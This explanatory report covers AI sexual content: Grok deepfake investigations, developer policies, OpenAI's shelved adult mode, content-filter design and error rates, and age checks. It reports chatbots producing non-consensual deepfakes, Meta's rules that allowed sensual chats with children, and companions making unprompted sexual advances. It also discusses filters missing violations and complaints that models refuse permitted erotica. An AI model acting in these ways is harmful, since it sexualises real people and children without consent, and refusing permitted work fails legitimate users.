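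In June 2026, WIRED found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still available on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). The next month, xAI sued a 67-year-old Grok user, accusing him of sexualising images of adults and children, as 24matins' *Un utilisateur de Grok poursuivi par xAI* (2026) reports.

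### The inquiries so far

Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok in January, and regulators in several other countries opened investigations. Of the main inquiries described here, only Canada's had produced a finding by early December 2026. In June the country's privacy commissioner found that X and xAI had broken federal privacy law by using people's images for sexual deepfakes without valid consent. The companies argued that users were responsible for what they made. The commissioner replied that the companies had built and hosted the tool and offered it as part of a business.

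Canada's privacy commissioner recommended suspending the Grok tool until it had safeguards, according to Narcity's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*. xAI agreed to some of his recommendations, but he would not declare the matter resolved because X and xAI had not shown that their new safeguards worked. X had removed 126 posts after reports from Canadian users. xAI said it had no reliable way to count deepfakes on its own app and website.

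In Britain, Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) was still open. Ofcom had narrowed it in October to X's duties on illegal content and had issued no provisional finding. The European Commission had not decided its case either. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, points out that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. She doubts that new rules, such as the EU ban on undressing tools that took effect in December, will help unless regulators enforce the old ones.

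In May, French prosecutors asked investigating judges to place Musk and his companies under formal investigation as part of a wider case about X, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). On 23 November, Virginia and Oregon sued the companies under consumer protection laws. Virginia alleges that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature" and that restricting image-making to subscribers merely made the abuse profitable (Rankin, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, 2026). xAI, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, says it promptly tightened its protections when "bad actors" misused the tool. No court has yet ruled on the states' claims.

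### What happens to the victims

Research on victims mostly concerns images that other people have seen or might see. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2021 study, led by McGlynn, that interviewed 75 people about sexual images made or shared without consent. It found harm well beyond the initial distress, including ruptured social lives, isolation and a continuing sense of threat. The Canadian commissioner likewise concluded that sexual deepfakes can damage a person's reputation, mental health and job prospects, and expose them to blackmail. He was judging the risk and did not measure how often these harms occur.

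Victims can also struggle to get images removed. In a 2024 experiment on X, also cited by Fontana and colleagues, researchers reported some sexual images as non-consensual and others as breaches of copyright. X quickly removed the images reported for copyright, but after three weeks it had removed none of those reported as non-consensual. The US Take It Down Act now requires platforms to remove non-consensual sexual images when victims ask.

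Little of this evidence applies to a private text role-play that the person depicted never sees. Suppose a man gives his chatbot girlfriend a colleague's name and personality. She can't be distressed by a role-play she doesn't know about, and nobody can shun her over it or threaten to publish it if nobody else reads it. Interview studies can't show whether she is harmed in some other way, because researchers can recruit only people who know what happened to them.

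She could still find out if the man's private requests leaked, as users' requests to Muah.ai did, or if he boasted about his chatbot or showed it to friends. People are less likely to mistake a leaked story than a realistic picture for a record of something she did, but the story could contain true details about her life. He might also begin to treat her differently at work, perhaps by mistaking ordinary friendliness for interest. No study has tested whether that happens.

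### Is a private fantasy a wrong to the person in it?

Privacy is one reason to restrict such role-play even if she never finds out. The Canadian commissioner treated a deepfake as personal information even though its content is false, because it appears to be about an identifiable person. He concluded that the companies needed express consent, since someone who posts a holiday photograph doesn't expect a company to turn it into sexual material. His inquiry covered only images, but much of this reasoning would also apply to a character description containing a colleague's name, job and appearance.

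The argument from dignity is that making a sexual chatbot of a real person disrespects her even if she never finds out. Most people already accept that someone can be wronged without knowing it, as when a man spies on a neighbour through her bedroom window.

But the man at the window sees something she meant to keep private, whereas the man with the chatbot only adds invented details to what he already knew. People often have sexual fantasies about colleagues and celebrities, and few would say this wrongs the person imagined. In *Introducing the Pervert's Dilemma* (2020), the philosopher Carl Öhman points out that if a private fantasy is acceptable, it is hard to explain why a deepfake that nobody else sees is not. He answers that deepfakes belong to a wider practice that degrades women, so they can't be judged one at a time. The great majority of people targeted with Grok were women, which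 fits his account. But this is a reason to oppose the practice in general, and it doesn't show that one unseen chat wrongs one particular person.

Even if the user does not wrong the colleague by imagining her in the role-play, the company wrongs her by storing and profiting from sexual text about her without her consent. Limits on companies are therefore easier to justify than punishing users for what they write in private. This objection to the company's part does not apply to a story that someone writes with a model on their own computer.

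## What sexual content do developers allow and forbid?

OpenAI, Meta, Character.AI and the company behind Grok all ban sexual content about children. Their rules on sexual content about adults differ much more. Some of the companies don't specify whether a chatbot may write consensual erotica or act out a rape in a story.

### What the written rules cover

OpenAI publishes two sets of rules. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, list what customers may not do with its products, and its *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the model should behave. OpenAI has updated the Model Spec since the October 2025 edition cited here, but the update summaries in its *Model Release Notes* mention no change on erotica.

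xAI, now SpaceX Super Intelligence, has one main document for users, SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), which took effect on 14 August. McGlynn and colleagues reviewed Character.AI's public rules for their March 2026 study.

Meta keeps its detailed chatbot rules internal, but some have gradually become public. In 2024 it told Business Insider that it did not permit user-built characters with "overly sexual attributes". TechBriefly (2025) describes the rules on minors that Meta adopted in 2025. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks companies' terms, records the minimum age that Meta set in May 2026.

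| Company and date of rules | Consensual adult erotica | Fictional non-consent | Sexual content about minors | Sexual content about real people | Minimum age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 and November 2026 | Only in artistic, scientific or similar contexts | Only in artistic, scientific or similar contexts | Banned, including in fiction | Non-consensual intimate content banned | Special rules for ages 13 to 17 |
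| SpaceXSI, August 2026 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Banned | Undressing and sexual depictions banned | Not mentioned |
| Character.AI, early 2026 | Pornography banned | No explicit ban | Banned | Sexual harassment and extortion banned | 13, but 18 for chat in Australia |
| Meta, 2024 to May 2026 | "Overly sexual" characters banned | Internal rules not released | Banned, along with romantic role-play | Intimate pictures of celebrities break its rules | 13, usually 16 in the EU |

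Meta's entries come from different years, so some may be out of date. Smaller companion services can be far more permissive. Chub AI, for example, has a menu of abuse categories.

OpenAI gives its rules different levels of authority. The ban on sexual content about minors is at the top level, which no instruction can override, and the model must refuse even to translate or edit such material. It may still discuss child abuse in sex education, or with someone describing their own experience, as long as it avoids graphic detail. The rule against erotica and non-consensual sex is one level lower and has exceptions for science, history, news, art and similar contexts. The model may also translate or edit an erotic passage the user supplies.

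The exception for art is hard to interpret. In the Model Spec's example, the model answers a request for a sexual short story with a version that is suggestive but not explicit, even though such a story would seem to qualify. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI relaxed these rules in February 2025, in a move away from "AI paternalism", and began to permit written erotica in appropriate contexts. A novelist who relies on the exception could still be refused an explicit scene. *OpenAI: The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No*, a thread on the company's user forum, makes this complaint and calls for an adult mode with age checks. One user in the thread asked what OpenAI counts as erotica.

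OpenAI's usage policies ban using its services for "sexual violence or non-consensual intimate content", but they don't mention consensual erotica or specify whether "sexual violence" includes fiction. They also forbid using a person's likeness without consent in ways that could make people think it is authentic. That rule wouldn't cover a private text role-play about a colleague, because nobody would think it was authentic. Only the ban on non-consensual intimate content could cover it, and the policies don't define that term.

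SpaceXSI's policy is most specific about the abuse that made Grok notorious. It bans undressing real people or otherwise altering their image or likeness to show them "in an intimate or sexual context". An earlier version, xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy*, banned depicting people "in a pornographic manner", which arguably did not cover a picture of a woman in a bikini. The current policy has no rule about erotica about fictional adults, and the company has allowed it in practice. Common Sense Media (2026) reported in a January risk assessment that Grok offered companion characters for "uncensored erotic roleplay".

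### OpenAI's adult mode

OpenAI has considered looser rules for adults since May 2024, when it published the first Model Spec and many users and developers asked for a "grown-up mode". In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI said it was exploring how to allow erotica in age-appropriate settings while still forbidding sexual deepfakes and revenge pornography.

That month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that he said OpenAI could keep minors out and should "treat adult users like adults". The company planned to launch the feature in December but then moved the date to early 2026, as its head of applications, Fidji Simo, confirmed in Built In's *ChatGPT Is Relaxing Its Rules Around Sexual Content*.

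In early March 2026, OpenAI again postponed the launch of its adult mode to work on things that mattered to more users. By then it had limited the plan to text. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting, says a spokesperson described the planned output as smut rather than pornography.

On 25 March the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the feature indefinitely. OpenAI told the newspaper it first wanted "long-term research on the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachments". As of 6 September, OpenAI had neither cancelled the plan nor set a launch date, according to the Brazilian newspaper Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). The OpenAI usage policies that took effect in November do not mention an adult mode.

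The autonomy argument for an adult mode is that adults can legally read and write erotica, and a company that refuses to help them is imposing its own taste. An adult mode can also still keep some limits. A Crítica describes OpenAI's proposal as one that would have allowed some categories for adults and kept others blocked.

OpenAI's council of eight experts on well-being and AI opposed allowing erotica in ChatGPT. Its members reportedly warned unanimously that minors would find ways to access it and that it could make users emotionally dependent on the chatbot. One member, referring to people who had killed themselves after becoming attached to ChatGPT, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach".

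The council's warning that some children would get in was the easier one to check. At one point OpenAI's age-prediction software mistook about 12 percent of underage users for adults. OpenAI replied that its software met industry standards and that no such system could be foolproof, which may be true but doesn't answer the council's objection.

The evidence on dependence is less direct. Iyer describes a study of 1,131 Character.AI users in which those who mainly wanted companionship reported lower well-being. This may be because unhappy people are more likely to seek a companion, and the finding concerns companionship rather than sex. Iyer also cites reports of heartbreak and depression among Replika users after the company removed erotic role-play. Those users were clearly attached, but sexual conversations may have been only part of the reason.

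People can also become dependent on a chatbot that refuses to write erotica. OpenAI had never released the adult mode, yet when it shelved the feature it already faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. Leaving out erotica therefore doesn't remove the danger that worried the council, though adding it could make the danger worse.

The risk of attachment probably depends on the form the erotica takes. A user who asks for one explicit story about two invented characters has less reason to grow attached to ChatGPT than a user whose chatbot plays a devoted lover every night. OpenAI could allow explicit stories but forbid the chatbot from playing a user's lover. A rule it added in October 2025 already discourages the model from fostering emotional reliance, even when a user sees it as a companion. The reports on the adult mode don't indicate whether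 OpenAI considered treating the two uses differently.

OpenAI's engineers had trained earlier models to avoid sexual content and found it difficult to make them produce it reliably. When they used training data that included sexual material, the models also wrote about incest and bestiality, and the engineers struggled to filter this out. A developer can easily write a rule that allows one category of sexual content and forbids another, but the model may still produce both.

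Some employees doubted that erotica fitted OpenAI's mission. Investors questioned why the company would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside". According to The Next Web, the investors' objection may have been decisive. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) likewise attributes the decision to pressure from staff and investors. OpenAI's public explanation mentions only the research. If money was the main reason, reassuring research results might not be enough to revive the plan.

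OpenAI has tightened its rules for teenagers. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) sets out principles for users aged 13 to 17, under which the model should refuse immersive sexual role-play. In August 2026, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT for teenagers that is also not allowed to suggest it has personal feelings for the user.

Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, takes this as an admission that OpenAI can switch off harmful features but leaves them on for adults. His argument contradicts Altman's. If a chatbot can mislead a 17-year-old by professing love, it can presumably mislead some 30-year-olds too. But an adult may enjoy the pretence while knowing it isn't real, and a rule strict enough to protect the most vulnerable adults would take that choice away from everyone else.

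### Meta's rules on romance with children

In August 2025 Reuters revealed that Meta's internal standards had allowed its chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. The document, titled "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", was more than 200 pages long and set out for staff what the chatbots could produce on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering teams and its chief ethicist had approved it, according to Computing's *Meta’s AI guidelines allowed chatbots to engage in sexualised chats with minors*.

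Meta's standards allowed a chatbot to praise a young child's body in affectionate terms, but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta doesn't allow children under 13 to have accounts, so this limit didn't cover the teenagers who were allowed to have them.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Dawn's *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* reports that Meta spokesman Andy Stone called the examples "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". He said the conversations should never have been allowed and that Meta already prohibited content that sexualised children, but acknowledged that the company had enforced its policies inconsistently.

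"Erroneous" is a weak explanation for the rules on how far a chatbot could go with a child, because someone had thought about them and written them down, and several departments had approved them. It is possible, though, that nobody senior read every example in such a long document.

Meta deleted the passages that permitted flirting and romantic role-play with children. According to eWeek's *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children*, it did not revise everything Reuters had questioned, and it declined to share an updated copy. Outsiders therefore could not check the new wording.

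The story led to a Senate investigation and a letter of protest from the National Association of Attorneys General. PC Gamer reports that within weeks Meta said it was retraining its chatbots and limiting teenagers to a selected group of AI characters. Meta later stopped teenagers from using any of the characters.

By late September it also had revised guidelines, which bar content that "enables, encourages, or endorses" child sexual abuse. They forbid romantic role-play if the user is a minor or if a user of any age asks the chatbot to play a minor. The second rule matters because age checks alone would not stop an adult from requesting a child character.

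Meta's guidelines also forbid giving minors advice about intimacy, which may go too far. Under a strict reading, Meta's chatbots couldn't answer a 15-year-old who asks how to turn down a boyfriend. OpenAI's rules allow more sex education.

### Who do the rules bind?

Most written rules focus on how users should behave and contain much less about what the model may do. McGlynn and colleagues argue that this lets companies treat an abusive reply as the user's breach of the terms, even though the model could have refused to write it. They call the terms of service "works of fiction" with regard to violence against women and girls.

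Their main example is Character.AI, which has rules for users, but they found no public document that governs what the model itself may write in an abusive role-play. They also criticise xAI for banning stalking and harassment without explaining how Grok would recognise and refuse a request for help with either. SpaceXSI's August 2026 policy still addresses users, who are free to use the service "to be a good human".

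A policy written only for users doesn't cover unwanted sexual advances by the chatbot. If a companion makes a sexual remark to an adult who didn't ask for one, the user has broken no rule.

Companies have a reasonable argument for some of these rules. OpenAI points out that a model often has no way to determine how someone will use its answer. In its example, a shopkeeper asks how shoplifters operate, but a thief could ask the same question. OpenAI treats any theft that follows as human misuse and handles it through its usage policies. The same reasoning applies to someone who asks how phone tracking works, who may fear a former partner or want to follow one.

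The argument is much weaker for role-play. If a character ignores a user's refusal or plays a child in a sexual scene, the problem is in the text itself, whatever the user does next. The company can write a rule about its model's replies without guessing anyone's intentions. Canada's privacy commissioner took a similar view of Grok's image tool.

OpenAI has partly closed the gap by publishing the Model Spec, its "formal framework for model behavior" (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). McGlynn and colleagues see a loophole in the rule that the model should not engage in gratuitous abuse or harassment "unless explicitly instructed to do so". They ask whether a user could invoke this exception in role-play.

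The loophole is narrower than their quotation suggests. The rest of the quoted sentence limits it to "a context that does not violate other principles", and the Model Spec's example is a professor who asks for jokes at his own expense. The rule on non-consensual sex also takes precedence over anything a user types. Their worry applies better to the same rule's exception for art, because a user can describe almost any role-play as fiction.

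Character.AI told eSafety that it runs classifiers on its models' replies. So the company restricts its models, but users and researchers can't compare the results with a published standard.

A published standard lets outsiders test whether a chatbot follows it, but does not guarantee that it will. OpenAI describes its own standard as a statement of what it intends. *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Dupré, 2026) reported in October that Common Sense Media had tested the teenage version of ChatGPT and found that its safeguards did not work as promised. Nobody could have made that finding about Meta's chatbots in early 2025, when the company's rules were secret and allowed romantic conversations with children.

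### Pressure from other businesses

Developers also depend on app stores and payment companies, which can impose their own rules. An app store can refuse to list an app, and a card company or payment processor can stop handling a website's payments. Either can push a developer to drop material that is legal. A small companion service that sells subscriptions through a phone app is especially vulnerable, since it could lose most of its customers if the app store removed it.

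Advertising networks have similar power. Google's *Sexually explicit content* rule, which applies to websites that carry its ads, bans graphic sexual text, images and video. It also bans promoting sexual deepfakes, and it bans non-consensual sexual themes, such as rape and incest, "whether simulated or real". The rule is stricter on fictional non-consent than the rules of OpenAI, SpaceXSI or Character.AI. A site with Chub AI's categories could not comply with it, but would not need to if it relied on subscriptions instead of ads.

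Google's rule applies to whatever is on the page, so a website owner can lose advertisements whether a user or a model wrote the content. The rule also treats simulated and real abuse alike, so it could penalize legitimate writing, such as a serious story about rape, as well as scenes written for arousal. Advertisers can check public character pages much more easily than private chats, so a site could pass their checks by removing content from its public pages while its models kept writing the same things in private.

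## How do content filters work, and what do they miss?

Companies can check a chatbot's training data, its characters, users' messages and the chatbot's replies, and each check misses things that another may catch. These filters work best on copies of known abuse images and plainly worded requests, and worst when the meaning depends on a much earlier part of the conversation or on outside facts, such as whether a name belongs to a real person.

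Suppose a user asks a user-built character for a sexual scene, and only the character's description shows that it is under 18. OpenAI, Meta, Character.AI and SpaceXSI all forbid such a scene, and a platform has several chances to stop it.

### Before anyone sends a message

Developers can first filter sexual content when they choose a model's training data. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) describes removing sexual material about children from this data so that the models do not learn to produce it. Runway, which makes video generators, also excludes sexual content about adults, according to its *Our Approach to Child Safety*.

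There is a technical reason for the stricter policy. eSafety warns that a model trained on innocent pictures of children and on adult pornography may be able to produce abuse images even if its training data contained none. A language model can presumably combine the two subjects in text as well. Excluding abuse material from the training data therefore makes the scene in the example less likely but can't rule it out.

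Companies that train on their users' chats have to filter those chats too. Chai told eSafety that it removed harmful chats before training and penalised unsuitable replies using a "Family Friendly Score". Nomi described a classifier that checks for child sexual exploitation and abuse material and self-harm before training, but did not mention one for pornography. If chatbots learn from sexual chats to make unwanted advances, as one of the Drexel researchers suspects, not filtering for pornography could be a serious gap.

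The developer then trains the model to refuse forbidden requests. This training could stop the scene in the example, because the model receives the character's description, including the age, along with the message. But training only changes how likely the model is to refuse. An instruction in the description to stay in character, or pages of earlier flirtation, can make a refusal less likely.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card (a model's safety report), shows why a developer might not rely on training alone. The August version of GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.914 on difficult tests of disallowed sexual content, down from 0.970 for the model it replaced. OpenAI released the new version with a separate check intended to stop graphic erotica from reaching users.

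A platform can also check a character when its author creates it. In the example, the age is easiest to find at this point. But many platforms allow teenage characters, and the sexual request comes later, in the chat. An author can also leave the age out. These checks could still catch a lot. Chub AI, for example, could have run the same keyword searches that Graphika did.

### The message and the reply

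When the user sends the message, the platform can run it through an input filter. A blocklist of banned words takes little computing power, and staff can add a new term within minutes. But it ignores what a word means in context, so it can block a question about breast cancer and let through a forbidden request made in everyday words. The message in the example doesn't mention age, so a list of words for children wouldn't flag it.

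A classifier can do better than a word list because it has learned from labelled examples how words are used together. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes one that other companies can use for free, within limits. The classifier scores each text in 13 categories and flags those where a violation is likely. Its "sexual" category covers writing meant to arouse but excludes sex education, a distinction that a word list can't make reliably.

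Even a good classifier can assess only the text it receives. If the platform sends it only the latest message, it will miss the character's age, just as the blocklist did. It also needs the character's description and the earlier messages, but processing them takes more computing power for every message. OpenAI says it uses "context-aware classifiers" in addition to checks on individual prompts. Chai told eSafety that its software analyses the goal of a conversation instead of flagging keywords.

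Rules also change, and a company may not want to train a new classifier each time. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a model that takes a written policy along with the content and judges whether the content breaks it. A platform could ban a new kind of content by editing the policy, although a vague policy would probably still produce inconsistent decisions.

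If the message passes, safety rules in the system prompt may still stop the scene. After the period that eSafety examined, Nomi added a hidden instruction for every companion to reject CSEA material and not to encourage self-harm. Such a rule is quick to add, and the model can apply it to the whole conversation. But the rule is only text in the input, alongside a description that may conflict with it, and the model may not follow it.

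If the model writes a sexual scene, an output filter may still block it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* describes separate checks on image requests and finished images, either of which can block the result. The output check matters most when the chatbot makes an unprompted sexual advance, because the user's message may contain nothing for an input filter to catch.

But an output filter may not stop the advance either. A flirtatious reply can be acceptable on a service for adults, and whether the user wanted it depends on what they said earlier. A filter that looks for explicit language will let through the praise and requests for secrecy that ParentsTogether Action's testers recorded. It also can't detect when a character has the name and job of the user's colleague.

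### Pictures, reviewers and reports

Companies can check uploaded pictures with hash matching. Software turns each picture into a short code, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of abuse images that experts have already confirmed. Mistakes are rare, and some versions still find a match after someone has resized the picture. But the method finds only known images, so it misses new photographs, newly generated pictures, and text role-plays like the one in the example.

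Companies use classifiers to detect new child sexual abuse images. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* distinguishes classifiers trained on real abuse images from those that rely on indirect signs, such as a person's apparent age. A classifier trained on real abuse images can find some images that the indirect method misses, including ones where the child's face isn't visible. Companies choosing a classifier usually can't tell which method it uses or how often it fails.

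On 16 November, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for its abuse-image classifier, with sections on the classifier's accuracy in live use and its known limitations. In *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, released the same day, OpenAI also announced messages that interrupt harmful behaviour and direct people to help.

OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* recommends the IWF's Image Intercept, a hash-matching service, for eligible small businesses with little technical expertise. Nomi let users upload pictures but told eSafety that it did not check them for known abuse images. It said its software could not reproduce the likeness of an uploaded picture, but the upload itself could still be illegal. OpenAI has found users uploading abuse images to ChatGPT and asking it to describe them.

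Human reviewers can judge difficult cases better than software, but they have to receive them first. OpenAI's experts review possible child abuse only when a classifier flags it, so they can correct its false positives but won't see the cases it misses. User reports reveal some of those cases, but a user who asked for a forbidden role-play has little reason to report it.

Companies can also send reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for reports of online child abuse. NCMEC received 67,000 reports involving generative AI in 2024, more than 14 times as many as the year before, according to figures that eSafety cites. Better detection may explain part of the increase. A report can lead to an investigation of someone whose request a filter would only have blocked. If the user in the example were on ChatGPT, OpenAI's stated policy would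 be to ban the account and, if apparent abuse material was involved, report it to NCMEC.

Developers can't fully test these safeguards. OpenAI points out that American law forbids red-teaming a model with child sexual abuse material, even simulated material, because creating or possessing it is a crime. The company supports legal protection for responsible testing. Without it, developers know less about how their models fail on this material than on most other kinds of content.

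### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a service handles 10 million messages, and 1,000 of them (1 in 10,000) break a rule. If the service's classifier catches 95 percent of violations and wrongly flags 1 percent of all other messages, it catches 950 violations and misses 50. It also flags 99,990 harmless messages, so fewer than 1 percent of the flagged messages break a rule.

Most of the classifier's flags are false alarms because harmless messages outnumber violations by almost 10,000 to one. If 1 message in 100 broke the rule, about half the messages the same classifier flagged would be violations. A filter can therefore do well on test data containing many violations and still produce mostly false alarms in ordinary use.

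The company can change the balance by moving the threshold, the score at which a message counts as a violation. A stricter threshold flags more messages. The percentages below are invented to illustrate a real trade-off.

| Setting | Violations caught | Violations missed | Harmless messages flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: catches 99%, wrongly flags 5% | 990 | 10 | 499,950 | 0.2% |
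| Middle: catches 95%, wrongly flags 1% | 950 | 50 | 99,990 | 0.9% |
| Loose: catches 80%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 800 | 200 | 9,999 | 7.4% |

Moving from the middle setting to the strict one catches 40 more violations and flags almost 400,000 more harmless messages, or about 10,000 for every extra violation caught. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens after a flag. If the chatbot writes a different reply, the user may not notice the mistake. If the company closes the account or reports the user to the authorities, even the loose setting is far too inaccurate to use alone.

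Human reviewers could sort the flags, but at 30 seconds each, the middle setting's 100,940 flags would take about 105 people an eight-hour day. Character.AI told eSafety that it had 16 moderators, including contractors.

A second classifier could reduce the work. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would confirm about 900 of the 950 violations and only about 1,000 of the harmless messages, so nearly half of the remaining flags would be right. But the two together would miss almost 100 violations instead of 50. In practice, classifiers trained on similar examples tend to make similar mistakes, so the second would probably help less.

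False alarms also add up for people who chat a lot. If errors were independent, someone who sends 100 harmless messages would have a 63 percent chance of at least one wrong flag at the middle setting. People who often discuss sex for legitimate reasons, such as survivors of abuse or teenagers with questions about puberty, would probably get more wrong flags.

Outsiders could do this calculation if a company published both error rates for its real traffic. OpenAI instead publishes a summary score for each category its moderation model covers, based on tests from September 2024. The score combines the share of violations caught with the share of flags that are correct, across all thresholds, and a perfect score is 1. The model scored 0.950 on sexual text and 0.872 on sexual text involving minors. These scores are not the percentage of decisions the model got right, and they don't apply directly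 to a service with a different mix of messages.

### What four companion companies told eSafety

eSafety asked Character.AI, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi for the error rates of their tools, and its findings include no numerical rate for any of them. Chub AI had none, and Nomi no longer recorded those it once had. Chai rated its tools' error rates as high, medium or low. Character.AI said it measured accuracy in several ways but that its methods did not produce a single error rate.

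The companies did say how many of their models had filters and how many people worked on safety. Their answers cover July to September 2025.

| | Character.AI | Chai | Chub AI | Nomi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models with prompt checks for new CSEA material | 100% | 33% | 56% | 67% |
| Models with prompt checks for pornography | 100% | 33% | 0% | 50% |
| Models with output checks for new CSEA material | 89% | 22% | 0% | 50% |
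| Models with output checks for pornography | 89% | 22% | 0% | 33% or 67% |
| Safety staff | 37 | 6.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Confirmed user reports of CSEA material | 1,527 | 8 | 47 | 2 |
| Confirmed user reports of pornography | 3,164 | 504 | No rule against it | 0 |
| Trained models on users' chats | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reported CSEA material to authorities | Known material in prompts, but not new | Did not say so | Images in prompts | Did not say so |

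Chai's percentages understate its filters' coverage because the totals include models that eSafety did not expect companies to check, such as those that only convert text to speech. Excluding such models, Chai checked the outputs of about two-thirds of its models, and Character.AI checked the outputs of all of its models. An outside company hosted Chai's remaining model and, according to Chai, checked what users sent but not what the model wrote.

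eSafety gives conflicting figures for the share of Nomi's models that had no output checks. For pornography, the share is 33 percent in the text and 67 percent in the chart caption. For self-harm, it is 17 percent in the text and 83 percent in the caption. Either the text or the caption may mistakenly give the share of models that had checks.

Even if the percentages of models with filters are correct, they don't show how many conversations the filters covered, because people may use one model far more than another. Nomi's percentages are consistent with it having six models, in which case one model could change its result by about 17 points. According to eSafety's text, Nomi checked neither prompts nor outputs for pornography on its main proprietary model. If most conversations ran on that model, most had no pornography filter.

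The counts of user reports don't measure how dangerous each service is. Character.AI had many more users than the others, and services that don't prohibit pornography can't confirm reports of it as violations. All 47 of Chub AI's reports concerned drawings and came from trusted flaggers (outside experts whose reports get special weight). Nomi's count may be zero because its users saw no pornography, or because the adults who saw it didn't mind.

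Character.AI had the most complete filters of the four companies, yet in three months its users made 1,527 reports of CSEA material that the company then confirmed. The filters evidently let some of that material reach users, although several reports may be about the same item.

The companies also responded differently when a filter detected prohibited content. Nomi suspended users for seven days if they repeatedly asked for CSEA material, which eSafety considered inadequate. Character.AI banned or suspended users when it detected new CSEA material in a model's reply, but not when it detected it in their prompts. Chai switched to a different model trained to refuse, but did not warn users that accessing such material could be a crime.

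eSafety did not test these answers, so they don't show how well any of the checks worked. Chai said it had since begun redirecting some harmful prompts in real time, and Nomi said it had since improved its detection of child abuse material.

### OpenAI's scores for teenagers

OpenAI publishes more about its own tests. In August 2026, its *GPT-5.6* card included scores for users under 18 for the first time. For sexual content, the test uses difficult examples based on real conversations and measures how well the model follows OpenAI's rules for teenagers. A score of 1 would mean the model never broke them.

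| Model | Under-18 score for sexual content |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.888 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 update | 0.958 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June 2026 update | 0.962 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | 0.971 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August 2026 | 0.984 |
| GPT-6 Luna, October 2026 | 0.904 (reported) |

The reported fall from 0.984 to 0.904 means that failures rose from about 16 to about 96 in every 1,000 test cases. OpenAI published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the system card for the newer models, on 7 October, and GPT-6 Luna began replacing its predecessor for ChatGPT's free users the next day. 华尔街见闻's *GPT-6今起免费用，拒答变少，话变多了* (2026), a Chinese news report on the card, also notes lower scores on sexual content. It reports a larger fall, from 0.927 to 0.734, on an under-18 test of whether the model avoids encouraging emotional dependence, which matters for teenagers who use ChatGPT as a companion.

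OpenAI chose difficult cases for this test and warns against using the scores to estimate how often failures happen in ordinary use. The scores therefore don't mean that one in ten of teenagers' conversations with GPT-6 Luna contains forbidden sexual content. ChatGPT has other safeguards that limit what teenagers can see.

Some of the fall could be due to chance. According to the August card, the GPT-5.6 models did not differ significantly from the GPT-5.5 versions, although the oldest of those scored only 0.888. If this finding covers every version and the sexual content test, a gap of almost 0.1 was not statistically significant, and the later fall is slightly smaller. OpenAI also changes its tests and grading over time, so it advises against comparing scores from different cards. But the apparent drop affects the model that free users get, so the model is worth testing again.

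OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, the company's larger model, improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in all six under-18 categories, including sexual content. OpenAI ran those tests with its protections for under-18s in place, so the results don't show what happens when ChatGPT mistakes a 15-year-old for an adult.

### Models without a host

Determined users sometimes get past the filters on hosted services. Most of these filters are separate programs on a company's servers, so people who download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer get the model without the input filter, the output filter or the check on uploaded pictures. No moderators review the chats, and no company reports them to NCMEC.

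Only the effects of the model's original training remain, and users can retrain the model on material they choose. A developer can offer a safety classifier as a separate download, as OpenAI does with gpt-oss-safeguard, but can't make anyone install it.

A company that runs an open-weight model as an online service can still add its own filters. Character.AI told eSafety that it checked the prompts sent to all its models, including the roughly 15 percent that outside volunteers had altered and shared.

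## How do companies keep children out, and how often do they fail?

Many chatbot companies ask users how old they are, which keeps out only the children who tell the truth. Others now estimate age from a person's face or from how they use their account, and both methods let some children through. In a US government test, the best facial program estimated that about 2 percent of 17-year-olds were 25 or older, and the worst made that error for more than half. OpenAI's software, which uses account behaviour, at one point misclassified about 12 percent of minors as adults.

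### Six ways to check an age

| Method | What it needs | How it misses a child | Which adults it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declared birth date | A date typed at sign-up | The child gives a false date | Almost none |
| App-store rating | An age on the store account | The child uses an adult's device | Those whose account shows the wrong age |
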